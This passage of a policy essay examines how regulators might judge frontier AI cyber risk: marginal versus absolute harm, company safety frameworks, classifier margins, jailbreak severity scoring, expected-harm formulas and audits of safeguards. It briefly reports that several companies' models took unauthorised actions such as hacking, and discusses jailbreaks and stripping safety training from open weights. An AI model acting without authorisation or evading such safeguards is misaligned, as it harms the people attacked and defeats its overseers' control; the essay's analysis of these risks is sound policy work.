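| First | 160 | 60 | Fails | Fails |
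| Second | 165 | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| Third | 167 | 2 | Passes | Fails |

If everybody obeys the marginal rule, the first developer to apply fails and harm stays at 100. The second and third models pass only if a developer has already released the first without permission. That developer has the market to itself for a while, and its next model will be compared with a baseline of 160 instead of 100. The rule therefore rewards the first developer to break it, unless the penalty outweighs these advantages.

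The absolute rule removes this incentive by blocking all three models. But if the first model is already out and nobody can recall it, holding back the third prevents only 2 of the 67 units of added harm, and holding back both the second and third prevents 7.

Once all three models are out, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would reduce harm by only 2 units, even though withdrawing all three would reduce it by 67. To address this, a regulator could use each model's Shapley value, which is its contribution averaged over every order in which the three might have appeared. That average is (60 + 5 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 22 units per model, so all three would fail a limit of 10. This shares out the responsibility fairly, but holding back the third model alone would still prevent only 2 units of harm.

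A marginal rule can also let harm build up even when nobody breaks it. Seven releases that each added 9 units would all pass, but total harm would reach 163, more than the 160 that was too much for the first model in the example.

### The argument for counting other models

A regulator's decision about one model can only affect the harm that depends on that model. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking the model hurts the developer and its customers and does almost nothing to protect potential victims. This describes the third release in the example well.

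Anthropic's earlier policy promised to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. It now describes managing this risk as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

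This argument can be right even though a company that sells models has an obvious interest in its conclusion. But it holds only if the other models are close substitutes, and a developer can choose a flattering comparison, so the comparison has to cover each dangerous skill separately. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general benchmarks but was far behind them in writing exploits. Citing its general scores to justify releasing a model with strong exploit skills would have been seriously misleading.

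Developers who count only the extra harm from their model should, in fairness, count only its extra benefits too. If the third model gives attackers almost nothing new, it probably gives defenders almost nothing new either, so blocking it would hurt defenders less than critics of a block suggest.

### The argument for ignoring them

The marginal harm from releasing a model is very hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues rely on an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. If a release added $5 billion a year in losses, the central estimate would rise by 1%, which is too little to detect in figures this uncertain. Yet California's frontier AI law treats a single incident with over $1 billion in damage as catastrophic.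 Capability tests have errors too, but testers can repeat the tests before release and report how large the errors are.

The rule also affects the baseline. Developers who know that a rival's release will make their own model easier to approve have less reason to object to it, and some may hurry to release theirs first. A regulator that treats the set of available models as fixed will overlook its own influence on what developers release.

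OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and urges governments to help them fix weaknesses before the same capabilities are widely available to attackers. In the invented example, suppose the second developer will release its model in six months regardless. Delaying the first release until then still avoids half a year at 60 extra units a year, or 30 units. If defenders use the time to patch their systems, the eventual increase will be smaller too. "Somebody else will release it soon" is therefore a poor argument against delay when no comparable model is out, though a much better one when two already are.

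Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to withhold a particular model, since the purpose of withholding it is to prevent harm. But it is a bad basis for deciding whether a developer must test and protect its model, because those duties would shrink for everyone as soon as one developer ignored them.

### What companies say about rivals' releases

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and acknowledge it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim.

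The last condition is supposed to avoid a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the worst on the market. OpenAI would have to find that lowering its safeguards did not meaningfully raise overall risk, but it makes that judgement itself, and the more dangerous the rival's release, the smaller OpenAI's own contribution will look. The clause also refers to a whole capability area, such as cybersecurity, rather than a specific level within it. Read literally, it could let OpenAI loosen its requirements for a model at the Critical level because a rival had released one at the High level.

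Another passage of the framework lets OpenAI take rivals' models into account without meeting any of these conditions. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of safeguards on other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore make a marginal difference to an ordinary approval without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

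The clause first appeared in a shorter form in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which said the company "may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported objections to that line. In its public case for releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as Critical, OpenAI relied on the model's own safeguards rather than the clause. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen those safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

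OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law, has three tiers of cyber capability. The lowest covers models whose help is "equivalent to publicly available resources". The middle tier covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. If somebody publishes the weights of a model that can do this, that model becomes a publicly available resource, and a new model with the same ability fits both tiers. OpenAI could avoid the overlap by comparing new models with the resources that were public on a fixed date, as its biological threshold does with the tools of 2021.

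Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" limits the comparison to some of the risks from systems on the market, but the policy doesn't explain how to tell which risks are unavoidable.

Anthropic sets more procedural requirements for using the marginal-risk argument than OpenAI does. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors' capabilities and safeguards. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the risk report without the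 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

Competitors can also cause Anthropic to raise its standards. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will match or exceed them. But "highly capable" here means able to automate AI research, so a model that was only very good at hacking would not trigger either commitment. The policy has no cyber threshold, so it is also unclear when the extra disclosures would apply to a cyber risk.

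Google DeepMind makes a more limited statement in its 2025 framework, saying that its measures will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted in Anterola and colleagues). This is a reason to want common rules, but it doesn't by itself permit the company to lower its safeguards.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined 12 companies' safety frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. They found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively over time. They want companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, partly because outsiders could then see when a company raised that limit. All 12 scored below 25% on defining such limits.

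The research centre GovAI is more sympathetic to Anthropic's change. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice, but also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right for a voluntary policy, which a company can abandon whenever competition makes it too costly. A regulator, however, can impose the same duty on every developer within its reach, so none of them loses business to another by complying.

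### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also lets a developer compare a new model with an existing one, but the existing model has to be safe, not merely available. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer", the developer can skip some of the work the code normally requires.

The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the developer has to compare its model's benchmark results and characteristics, such as architecture, with those of a model already shown to comply with the code. The developer therefore needs enough information about the compliant model to make a proper comparison.

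A developer that shows its new model is at least as safe as one already available does not have to bring in independent external evaluators. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If it shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar protections, it will have little left to do for those two.

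This is sensible for a family of models, where the smaller ones usually have the same weaknesses in a milder form. It would work less well for a variant with different safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, for instance, has roughly the same ability as GPT-5.5 but refuses fewer requests, so equal benchmark scores would not show that it is similarly safe.

A rival's closed model would hardly ever qualify as the reference, because the visibility requirement seems to exclude it in practice unless the rival agrees to share the details. A developer could buy access and run benchmarks on the model, though the rival's safeguards might block many of the cyber tasks. But the developer could not inspect the architecture or see exactly which filters and monitoring the rival uses. According to the code, a developer typically has this kind of information only about its own models.

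An open-weight model is much easier to inspect, since anyone can examine and test its parameters. But a developer could cite one only if it had also been shown to comply with the code, even if attackers already have it.

The code does not produce the perverse result in the three-release example because nobody has shown that the first model, released without permission, is safe, so the second and third developers cannot use it as a reference. But the code also offers no relief to a developer whose model would add almost nothing to the harm that an unsafe rival is already causing. The provision lets developers avoid repeating safety work, but it cannot settle the argument about marginal risk.

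### Narrowing the comparison

A regulator that still wants to consider marginal risk could limit which existing models count in the comparison. In the invented example, suppose the second developer has strong safeguards and asks to compare its model with the first developer's. If the regulator counts the first model, the second adds 5 units and passes. If it doesn't, the second model is treated as the first of its kind and fails at 60. The table shows how three limits would work.

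| Models that count | First model is closed, has equal safeguards and was released unlawfully | First model is closed, has weak safeguards and was released lawfully | First model is open-weight, has no safeguards and was released lawfully abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfully released | Does not count | Counts | Depends on whose law applies |
| Equal safeguards | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
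| Open-weight | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

Counting only lawful releases removes the advantage of breaking the rule, because an unlawful model no longer helps anyone get approval. But the regulator must then be able to take that model off the market, or the developer that broke the rule will keep selling it while competitors that follow the rule wait. The regulator can feasibly do this if the model is closed and it has power over the developer. The limit would also start from a high baseline, since models released before the rule took effect, such as GPT-5.5, which went on general sale without needing anyone's permission, would presumably count as lawful.

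If a new model is compared only with models that have equal safeguards, its developer can't use a rival's carelessness as an excuse. However, an attacker will often choose the product with the weakest safeguards, so leaving that product out makes the estimate of marginal harm less accurate. Two developers with equally poor filters could also cite each other's models, unless the regulator set a minimum standard as well.

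Counting only open-weight models as already available has a better justification, because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. A regulator can still prevent harm from closed models by ordering their developers to act together. This rule would also stop three companies with closed models from using one another's releases to justify their own.

The choice of which models to count would have made a large difference in July 2026, when Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models in writing exploits. A regulator that counted every model would have concluded that another American model with this skill added little, while one that counted only open-weight models would have concluded that it added a lot. The second regulator would have misjudged what attackers could get that month, but would have recognised that the American developers could still limit the skill.

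The main problem with counting only open weights is that a single publication can make the test easier for every developer. A developer that wanted weaker rules could publish its own model or help somebody else publish one. If the regulator counts only lawfully released open-weight models, the first model to be published is tested against a baseline of 100 and fails. This restriction prevents the problem as long as every developer needs the regulator's permission.

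### When the comparison model is foreign

A developer in another country may not need that permission. Suppose the first model in the example comes from abroad, where it is lawful, and anyone can download it. The domestic regulator cannot then bring harm back down from 160 to 100. It could prevent 7 units of harm by blocking both domestic models, but the 60 units added by the foreign model would remain.

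Ignoring the foreign model would mean judging domestic developers against an outdated picture of what is available. But if the regulator counts it, the country with the weakest rules effectively sets the baseline for everyone else. Domestic developers could also lobby against international limits, knowing that each foreign release would make their own approvals easier. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require, to avoid a race to the bottom. Until they do, counting a foreign model that nobody can recall seems less bad than ignoring it, since the model stays available either way.

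Defenders also have reason to want the domestic release because a bank or power company may be unwilling, or forbidden, to run a foreign model on its most sensitive systems. Criminals can use whatever works, so a domestic model with the same capabilities could help defenders considerably and attackers hardly at all. If all three developers were in the same country, the existing models might reduce both the benefits and the harms of releasing another.

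A closed foreign model is a harder case because its developer could still restrict it, or its government could order the developer to, but the domestic regulator can do neither. Whether the model should count as already available depends on who is likely to use it. If the main worry is a foreign intelligence agency, a model from a friendly country may be little use to that agency if the developer checks its customers, whereas a model made in the agency's own country would be easy for it to get. Export law has its own test for whether a product is available abroad, but the test was not designed for an online service whose filters can change overnight.

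The regulator should require the developer making the comparison to provide evidence for each skill. A developer could cite Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, to support a claim about network intrusion but not one about exploit writing, which AISI did not test. The developer should also have to show that attackers can use the foreign model at a realistic cost, because a model with published weights is less available if it needs rare hardware to run.

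Even a good comparison shows only that holding the domestic model back would achieve little, which does not justify letting the developer drop its safeguards. Blocking the model deprives all its users of it, while a filter mainly affects people who make dangerous requests and may prevent some of the 5 units that the release would otherwise add. A regulator could therefore allow the release because an equally capable foreign model can no longer be withdrawn, and still require the safeguards that the foreign model lacks.

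## Counting safeguards and the form of release

A regulator that makes safeguards a condition of release needs a way to judge what those safeguards achieve. Capability tests don't measure this, because testers usually switch the safeguards off first. A model gets the same score whether its developer keeps it in-house or lets anyone download it, although the danger to other people is very different.

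### The same weights, four kinds of access

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to vetted users, sell it to the public behind classifiers, or publish the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) draws on earlier research that treats release as a gradient, with the developer giving up some control at each step. If only employees use the model, the developer knows every user. It can vet outside users before giving them access, and remove any who misuse the model. A public service is open to strangers, so the developer depends much more on classifiers and monitoring, and it loses both once people can download the weights.

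Anthropic used two of these forms for one set of weights when it sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to selected partners. OpenAI has used two forms for one risk rating, so that rating alone does not show who will get a model. In November 2026 it limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers and released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, although it had rated both models Critical.

This is roughly how the companies' frameworks are supposed to work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that reaches a capability threshold could enable serious harm without additional safeguards, so the developer has to add them. Somebody still has to decide whether a given set of safeguards is good enough for a given group of users.

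A regulator should therefore approve a model for a specific form of release. If a developer has approval to offer a model to 100 vetted companies and then wants to sell it to everyone, the regulator should make a new decision, even if the weights haven't changed.

### How a classifier's safety margin works

The classifiers on a public model have to separate requests that often look alike. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories it uses for cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.

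| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
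| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

No classifier can separate these categories perfectly. One that blocked only requests that looked clearly dangerous would miss dangerous requests with innocent wording. Anthropic therefore also blocks requests that are probably harmless, and lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. The probably harmless requests that are blocked make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

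Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 security-related requests are harmful, and that a classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a cut-off. With a high cut-off, it blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. With a lower cut-off, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. The lower cut-off therefore stops nine more harmful requests but mistakenly blocks 1,300 more harmless ones, or about 144 for each additional harmful request stopped. These numbers are invented, but this kind of trade-off is hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Whether the lower cut-off is justified depends on what the nine requests were for, and most people would probably accept it if they were for exploits against hospital networks.

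Fable 5's users lose less than the number of blocks suggests, because Anthropic tells them when a request is blocked and sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Someone with an easy debugging problem may hardly notice the switch. A defender with a very hard problem loses more, because the stronger model would have made a difference. Penetration testers lose most, because the classifiers are designed to block much of their ordinary work. Vetted access can restore some of what these users lose, because the developer no longer has to guess from the wording of a request whether the person is a defender.

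The developer can also change the margin after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the model's biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests than at launch. The update helped biologists, but a regulator who approves a model with a wide margin is approving a setting that the developer can change soon afterward. The regulator would need to approve a minimum standard for the classifier and ask for a new test after any large change.

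Such a test should measure mistaken blocks as well as missed attacks, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a public index that measures both. The index combines four existing evaluations with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. A regulator would want both measurements for cyber requests alone.

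A high blocking rate can be misleading if an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts at a harmful request, and the attempts are independent, a person who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Monitoring is valuable because the developer can detect the failed attempts and close the account before one works.

### Scoring a jailbreak

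Classifiers will sometimes fail, and some failures are more serious than others. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and minor ones, which only get the model to do something inside the safety margin. If the margin is wide, an attacker who gets past the classifier with a minor jailbreak may still gain little of use.

Software security has a standard way to express how bad a flaw is, called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). There was nothing like it for jailbreaks in June 2026, which is partly why Anthropic and the US government could look at the same bypass and disagree so badly. Anthropic then began drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

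- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique in the first place.

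In the July draft, Anthropic adds the scores for the four criteria to give a jailbreak a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance when a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes worse in combination with another, but they can't lower it. Because the scores are added, a technique that is easy and widely known can partly make up for a small capability gain. But if the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

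The capability gain therefore matters more than the other criteria, and it depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, since the example assumes that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

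According to Anthropic's evidence, several weaker models produced the same outputs as Fable 5 did in the June bypass. If that makes the capability gain zero, the framework rates the bypass level 0, however easy it was to use. If the officials had judged the gain to be small but real, the other three criteria would have counted, and the level could have been higher. The framework would not have settled the dispute by itself, but both sides would have seen from it that they needed to compare Fable 5's outputs with those of other models.

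By contrast, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in the same month would have scored at or near the maximum on both capability gain and breadth, because it would have given an attacker roughly the abilities of Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's account had no equal. Those two scores would have been the same even if experts had taken months to find the technique and had kept it secret.

By December, the same universal jailbreak would have given an attacker less, because one who wanted help with network intrusion could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. It might still have provided a large gain in writing exploits, since nobody had shown that Kimi matched Mythos 5 at that skill. The capability gain should be scored separately for each skill, and the highest score should be used.

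The baseline is a harder problem when the other models also provide the capability only after a jailbreak. In July the research group FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions to find out what it would cost to make each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Suppose a new jailbreak gets Fable 5 to do something that a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can also do. An attacker with $300 gains little from it, so a low score would be accurate. But poor safeguards at one company would then make failures at every other company look less serious.

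For that reason, the score is better suited to deciding how quickly a developer must respond to a jailbreak, and a regulator shouldn't use it alone to decide whether a repair is required. A level 4 jailbreak might justify suspending the affected feature the same day, while a level 1 jailbreak could wait for the next classifier update. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

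The draft also leaves open who does the scoring. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers' responses to reports seem to depend more on outside pressure than on the severity of the risk. It credits Anthropic for its new reporting programme for Fable 5's cyber jailbreaks, which lets researchers submit without a confidentiality agreement and report the same technique to other developers. But Anthropic set up the programme after the government had forced the model offline, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical risks. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to find the capability gain small, and the rule against lowering a score doesn't help if the score was too low from the start.

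Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. This appears to be a later version of the framework discussed above. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named as partners in June, so a shared scale now has a better chance of covering the main American developers. They would still be scoring their own products unless a regulator or another outside body took over.

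### Expected harm and the 1.5% target

A jailbreak score describes one failure, whereas a release decision depends on all the ways people might misuse the model. Anterola and colleagues try to capture this in an estimate of expected harm. They divide cyber crime into pathways, such as phishing and ransomware, and for each one they calculate:

expected annual harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

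The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $50 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm becomes $96 million, so AI adds $46 million. Anterola and colleagues also hold the harm per success fixed in their main calculation, and let AI increase the number of attacks and, on some pathways, the chance of success.

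They then multiply the result by an exposure figure for the form of release. Public access through the developer's service counts as 1, more restricted access counts as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1 because anyone can strip out the safeguards and build the model into attack tools. If vetted access had an exposure of 0.02, the $46 million in the example would fall to $920,000.

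For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the team estimates that public access would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would require reducing exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its public-access level, and a $500 million limit would require about 0.74%. To meet either limit, user checks, monitoring and security would together have to prevent more than 98% of the harm from public access.

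On these figures, only internal use falls clearly below the limit. Ordinary public access remains above it even with strong safeguards. Vetted access might be acceptable, but only if independent audits confirmed that the controls worked as well as these figures assume.

The team acknowledges that its inputs are weak. The exposure figures and most of the others are its own starting assumptions, not derived from measurements. The total also scales with the $500 billion estimate of cybercrime's annual cost. The table shows how the target changes across the range of that estimate.

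| Annual harm without AI | Harm added by AI with public access | Exposure needed to stay at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |

Public access exceeds the limit in every row, and Anterola and colleagues make strong claims only about that result. But the range for cybercrime is only one of the uncertainties. The headline figure takes the success rate for one class of skilled attackers from The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts against a network without defenders. The paper also gives a rough stage-by-stage estimate of about 8% for the same class, based on work on ransomware. That estimate is a placeholder and isn't included in the total, but a sevenfold difference between two estimates of the same success rate suggests that the true range is much wider than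 the table shows.

The estimate also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues test how much this matters by assuming that AI defences cancel part of the harm from the most basic crimes (phishing, business email fraud and common malware), which make up $49.65 billion of the total. If defences cancelled half of that harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. Both figures are far above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access still holds.

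Writing a phishing email doesn't require a model that can finish a 32-step intrusion, so weaker models already on sale could cause much of the $49.65 billion in that breakdown. Holding back a new model wouldn't prevent that harm. If only the $18.25 billion from more advanced attacks is counted, the target is about 5.5% instead of 1.5%. The same trusted access scheme could fail at 1.5% and pass at 5.5%.

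Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion limit from California's frontier AI law, which applies it to a single incident, but they compare it with a total for a full year. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only to indicate scale. It can still mislead in both directions. A hundred thousand frauds costing $10,000 each would reach $1 billion without a single catastrophe. A 2% annual chance of a $20 billion attack would stay under the limit, with an expected cost of $400 million, even though the attack would be twenty times the size that California treats as catastrophic. A regulator concerned mainly with disasters needs a separate limit on their probability.

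Using one exposure figure for everybody also hides which attackers get through. The paper's fuller equation allows a different exposure for each pathway, which can change the estimate of added harm a lot. Suppose user checks cut exposure to 0.1% for basic crime and 5% for advanced attackers, who are better at faking credentials. The added harm is then about $0.96 billion, just within the limit. If exposure for advanced attackers is 10% instead, the added harm rises to about $1.9 billion, even though the checks still stop nearly all ordinary criminals.

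So 1.5% is too uncertain to put into a regulation, but the formula shows what a regulator would have to find out. Crime statistics are too imprecise to show whether a release met the target, so the evidence has to come from the safeguards.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of a model by six weeks because its safeguards weren't ready, and limited its own employees' use of the model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He said the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

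Expected-harm estimates of the kind above only cover people misusing a model, so they would make internal use look like the safest option by far. Anthropic was also worried that the model might take unauthorised actions on its own, such as hacking, as several companies' models had done over the summer. Checks on users don't address this risk, so Anthropic limited employees' use of the model while it carried out more tests and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

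A short delay is a proportionate response to a problem that the developer can fix. Over six weeks, Anthropic loses some sales and defenders go without a better model, but the public does not get a model with a weak classifier. The weakness is that Anthropic chose the standard and will decide when it has met it. A regulator could impose the same delay with a stated standard, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that the classifiers may miss in an independent test, so that the developer would know what it had to do to release the model.

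Anthropic has also brought outside evaluators into the company, including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. They have what Amodei calls "employee-like access" to its models. This could make an audit much more informative, because an outsider with an ordinary account sees only whether a request got through, not what the monitoring team noticed afterwards.

### Evidence for an audit

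To check whether restricted access reduces exposure, Anterola and colleagues want data on user checks, monitoring, jailbreaks, stolen accounts, indirect purchases, insiders and the security of the weights. Some of these figures may not be public for any developer. The table shows how an auditor could collect them.

| Safeguard | What the auditor needs to know | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| User checks | The share of unsuitable applicants who get approval | Apply with false identities and plausible cover stories |
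| Control of accounts | How often thieves take over approved accounts or customers resell access | Examine logs and past investigations |
| Refusals and classifiers | The share of harmful requests that get through, the cost of a reliable jailbreak, and the share of harmless requests blocked | Have independent teams attack every model under the same conditions |
| Monitoring | The share of misuse that it misses, and how long a response takes | Stage realistic misuse without warning the monitoring team |
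| Weight security | Whether an outsider or employee could copy the weights | Try to break in, and review who has access |

The auditor needs to combine the results carefully, because the safeguards' failures may not be independent. If user checks wrongly accept 5% of attackers and monitoring misses 30% of misuse, exposure seems to be 1.5% (0.05 × 0.3), exactly on the target. But someone skilled enough to fool the user checks is probably also better at avoiding the monitors. If monitoring misses 80% of what these people do, exposure is 4%.

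The auditor also needs to make enough attempts. To show with 95% confidence that user checks wrongly accept fewer than 1.5% of attackers, it would have to submit about 200 false applications and have every one rejected. This is feasible for a company with thousands of customers. For a programme with 20 partners, the auditor would have to examine each partner individually instead.

Weight security deserves more attention than it would get if each row of the table counted equally. A thief who publishes stolen weights gives everybody access, which makes all the other safeguards irrelevant. Suppose there is a 2% chance that this happens at the start of the year. That chance alone adds about two percentage points to expected exposure, because open weights are at least as exposed as a public service. This exceeds the whole 1.5% allowance, so a developer could miss the target even with perfect user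 checks.

Testing every developer in the same way would make the evidence more useful, as FAR.AI's comparison of four models showed. FAR.AI has also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, so it is hard for a developer to object that the standard is impractical. The standard may still be insufficient, because a defence that works for today's models may be too weak for the next ones.

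Access is the other practical difficulty. After the June orders, Anthropic promised to let government partners test its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to share new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak, so that officials can test those too. An audit done only before release would miss any account theft, resale or loosening of the safety margin that happened afterwards.

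### Once the weights are public

Most of the rows in that table no longer apply once a developer publishes the weights. The developer has no user checks to test and no accounts to close, nobody monitors what people do with the model on their own computers, and the weights are no longer secret, so they don't need protecting.

Refusal training stays in the published weights, but someone who wants to remove it can do so quickly. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model through the developer's own retraining service, but in that case the developer can detect the attempt and cut off access to the altered model.

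An audit of the original model therefore provides little information about the versions people will use. People might retrain the model to stop refusing requests, combine it with a different model, or build it into an automated hacking tool, and then upload the result. Nobody has to test these versions before others download them, and the original developer may not know they exist.

Before publication, an auditor can still measure the model's capability with the safeguards off, as for any other model, and check whether the safeguards survive an attempt to remove them by retraining. Publication makes capability easier to study because any researcher can repeat the tests. An auditor can also test the developer's hosted version, but a good result there wouldn't mean much, since a criminal can use a copy with the safeguards removed.

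Toh and Jain conclude that developers should publish the weights of less capable models and keep those of frontier models behind vetted access. They accept that open weights have real benefits, such as private use, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few companies, but think that for frontier models the lack of any control after release outweighs these benefits. Their argument is convincing for a model with a dangerous skill that no downloadable model yet has, but weaker for one that only matches what is already public.

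In either case, a regulator should not count an open-weight model's refusals as a safeguard if cheap retraining can remove them. The regulator has to base its decision on what the model can do without them, with some allowance for the better tools that others will build around it later.

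## Revising a threshold after a capability has spread

A threshold that covers two or three models when a regulator writes it may cover dozens a year later, some of them free to download. The regulator can then keep it, raise it or remove it. American officials faced this choice repeatedly with fast computers, and also with encryption and hacking tools. They often had good reasons to relax the limits, but they could rarely show how they had chosen the new ones.

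### Export limits on fast computers

The United States controlled exports of fast computers because they help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from a computer's design, mainly the clock rate of its processors, rather than by running programs on it.

From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Western Europe could buy almost anything, and Iran and North Korea almost nothing. The table's limits from 1996 on are those for a middle group that included China, Russia and India. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of these changes for Congress.

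| Announced | Speed above which an export needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 500 MTOPS for most destinations; 1,500 as the definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
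| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years. Processors were doubling in power about every eighteen months, which would have justified a rise of only about a hundredfold. Part of the difference arose because officials had begun to base the limit on machines with many processors.

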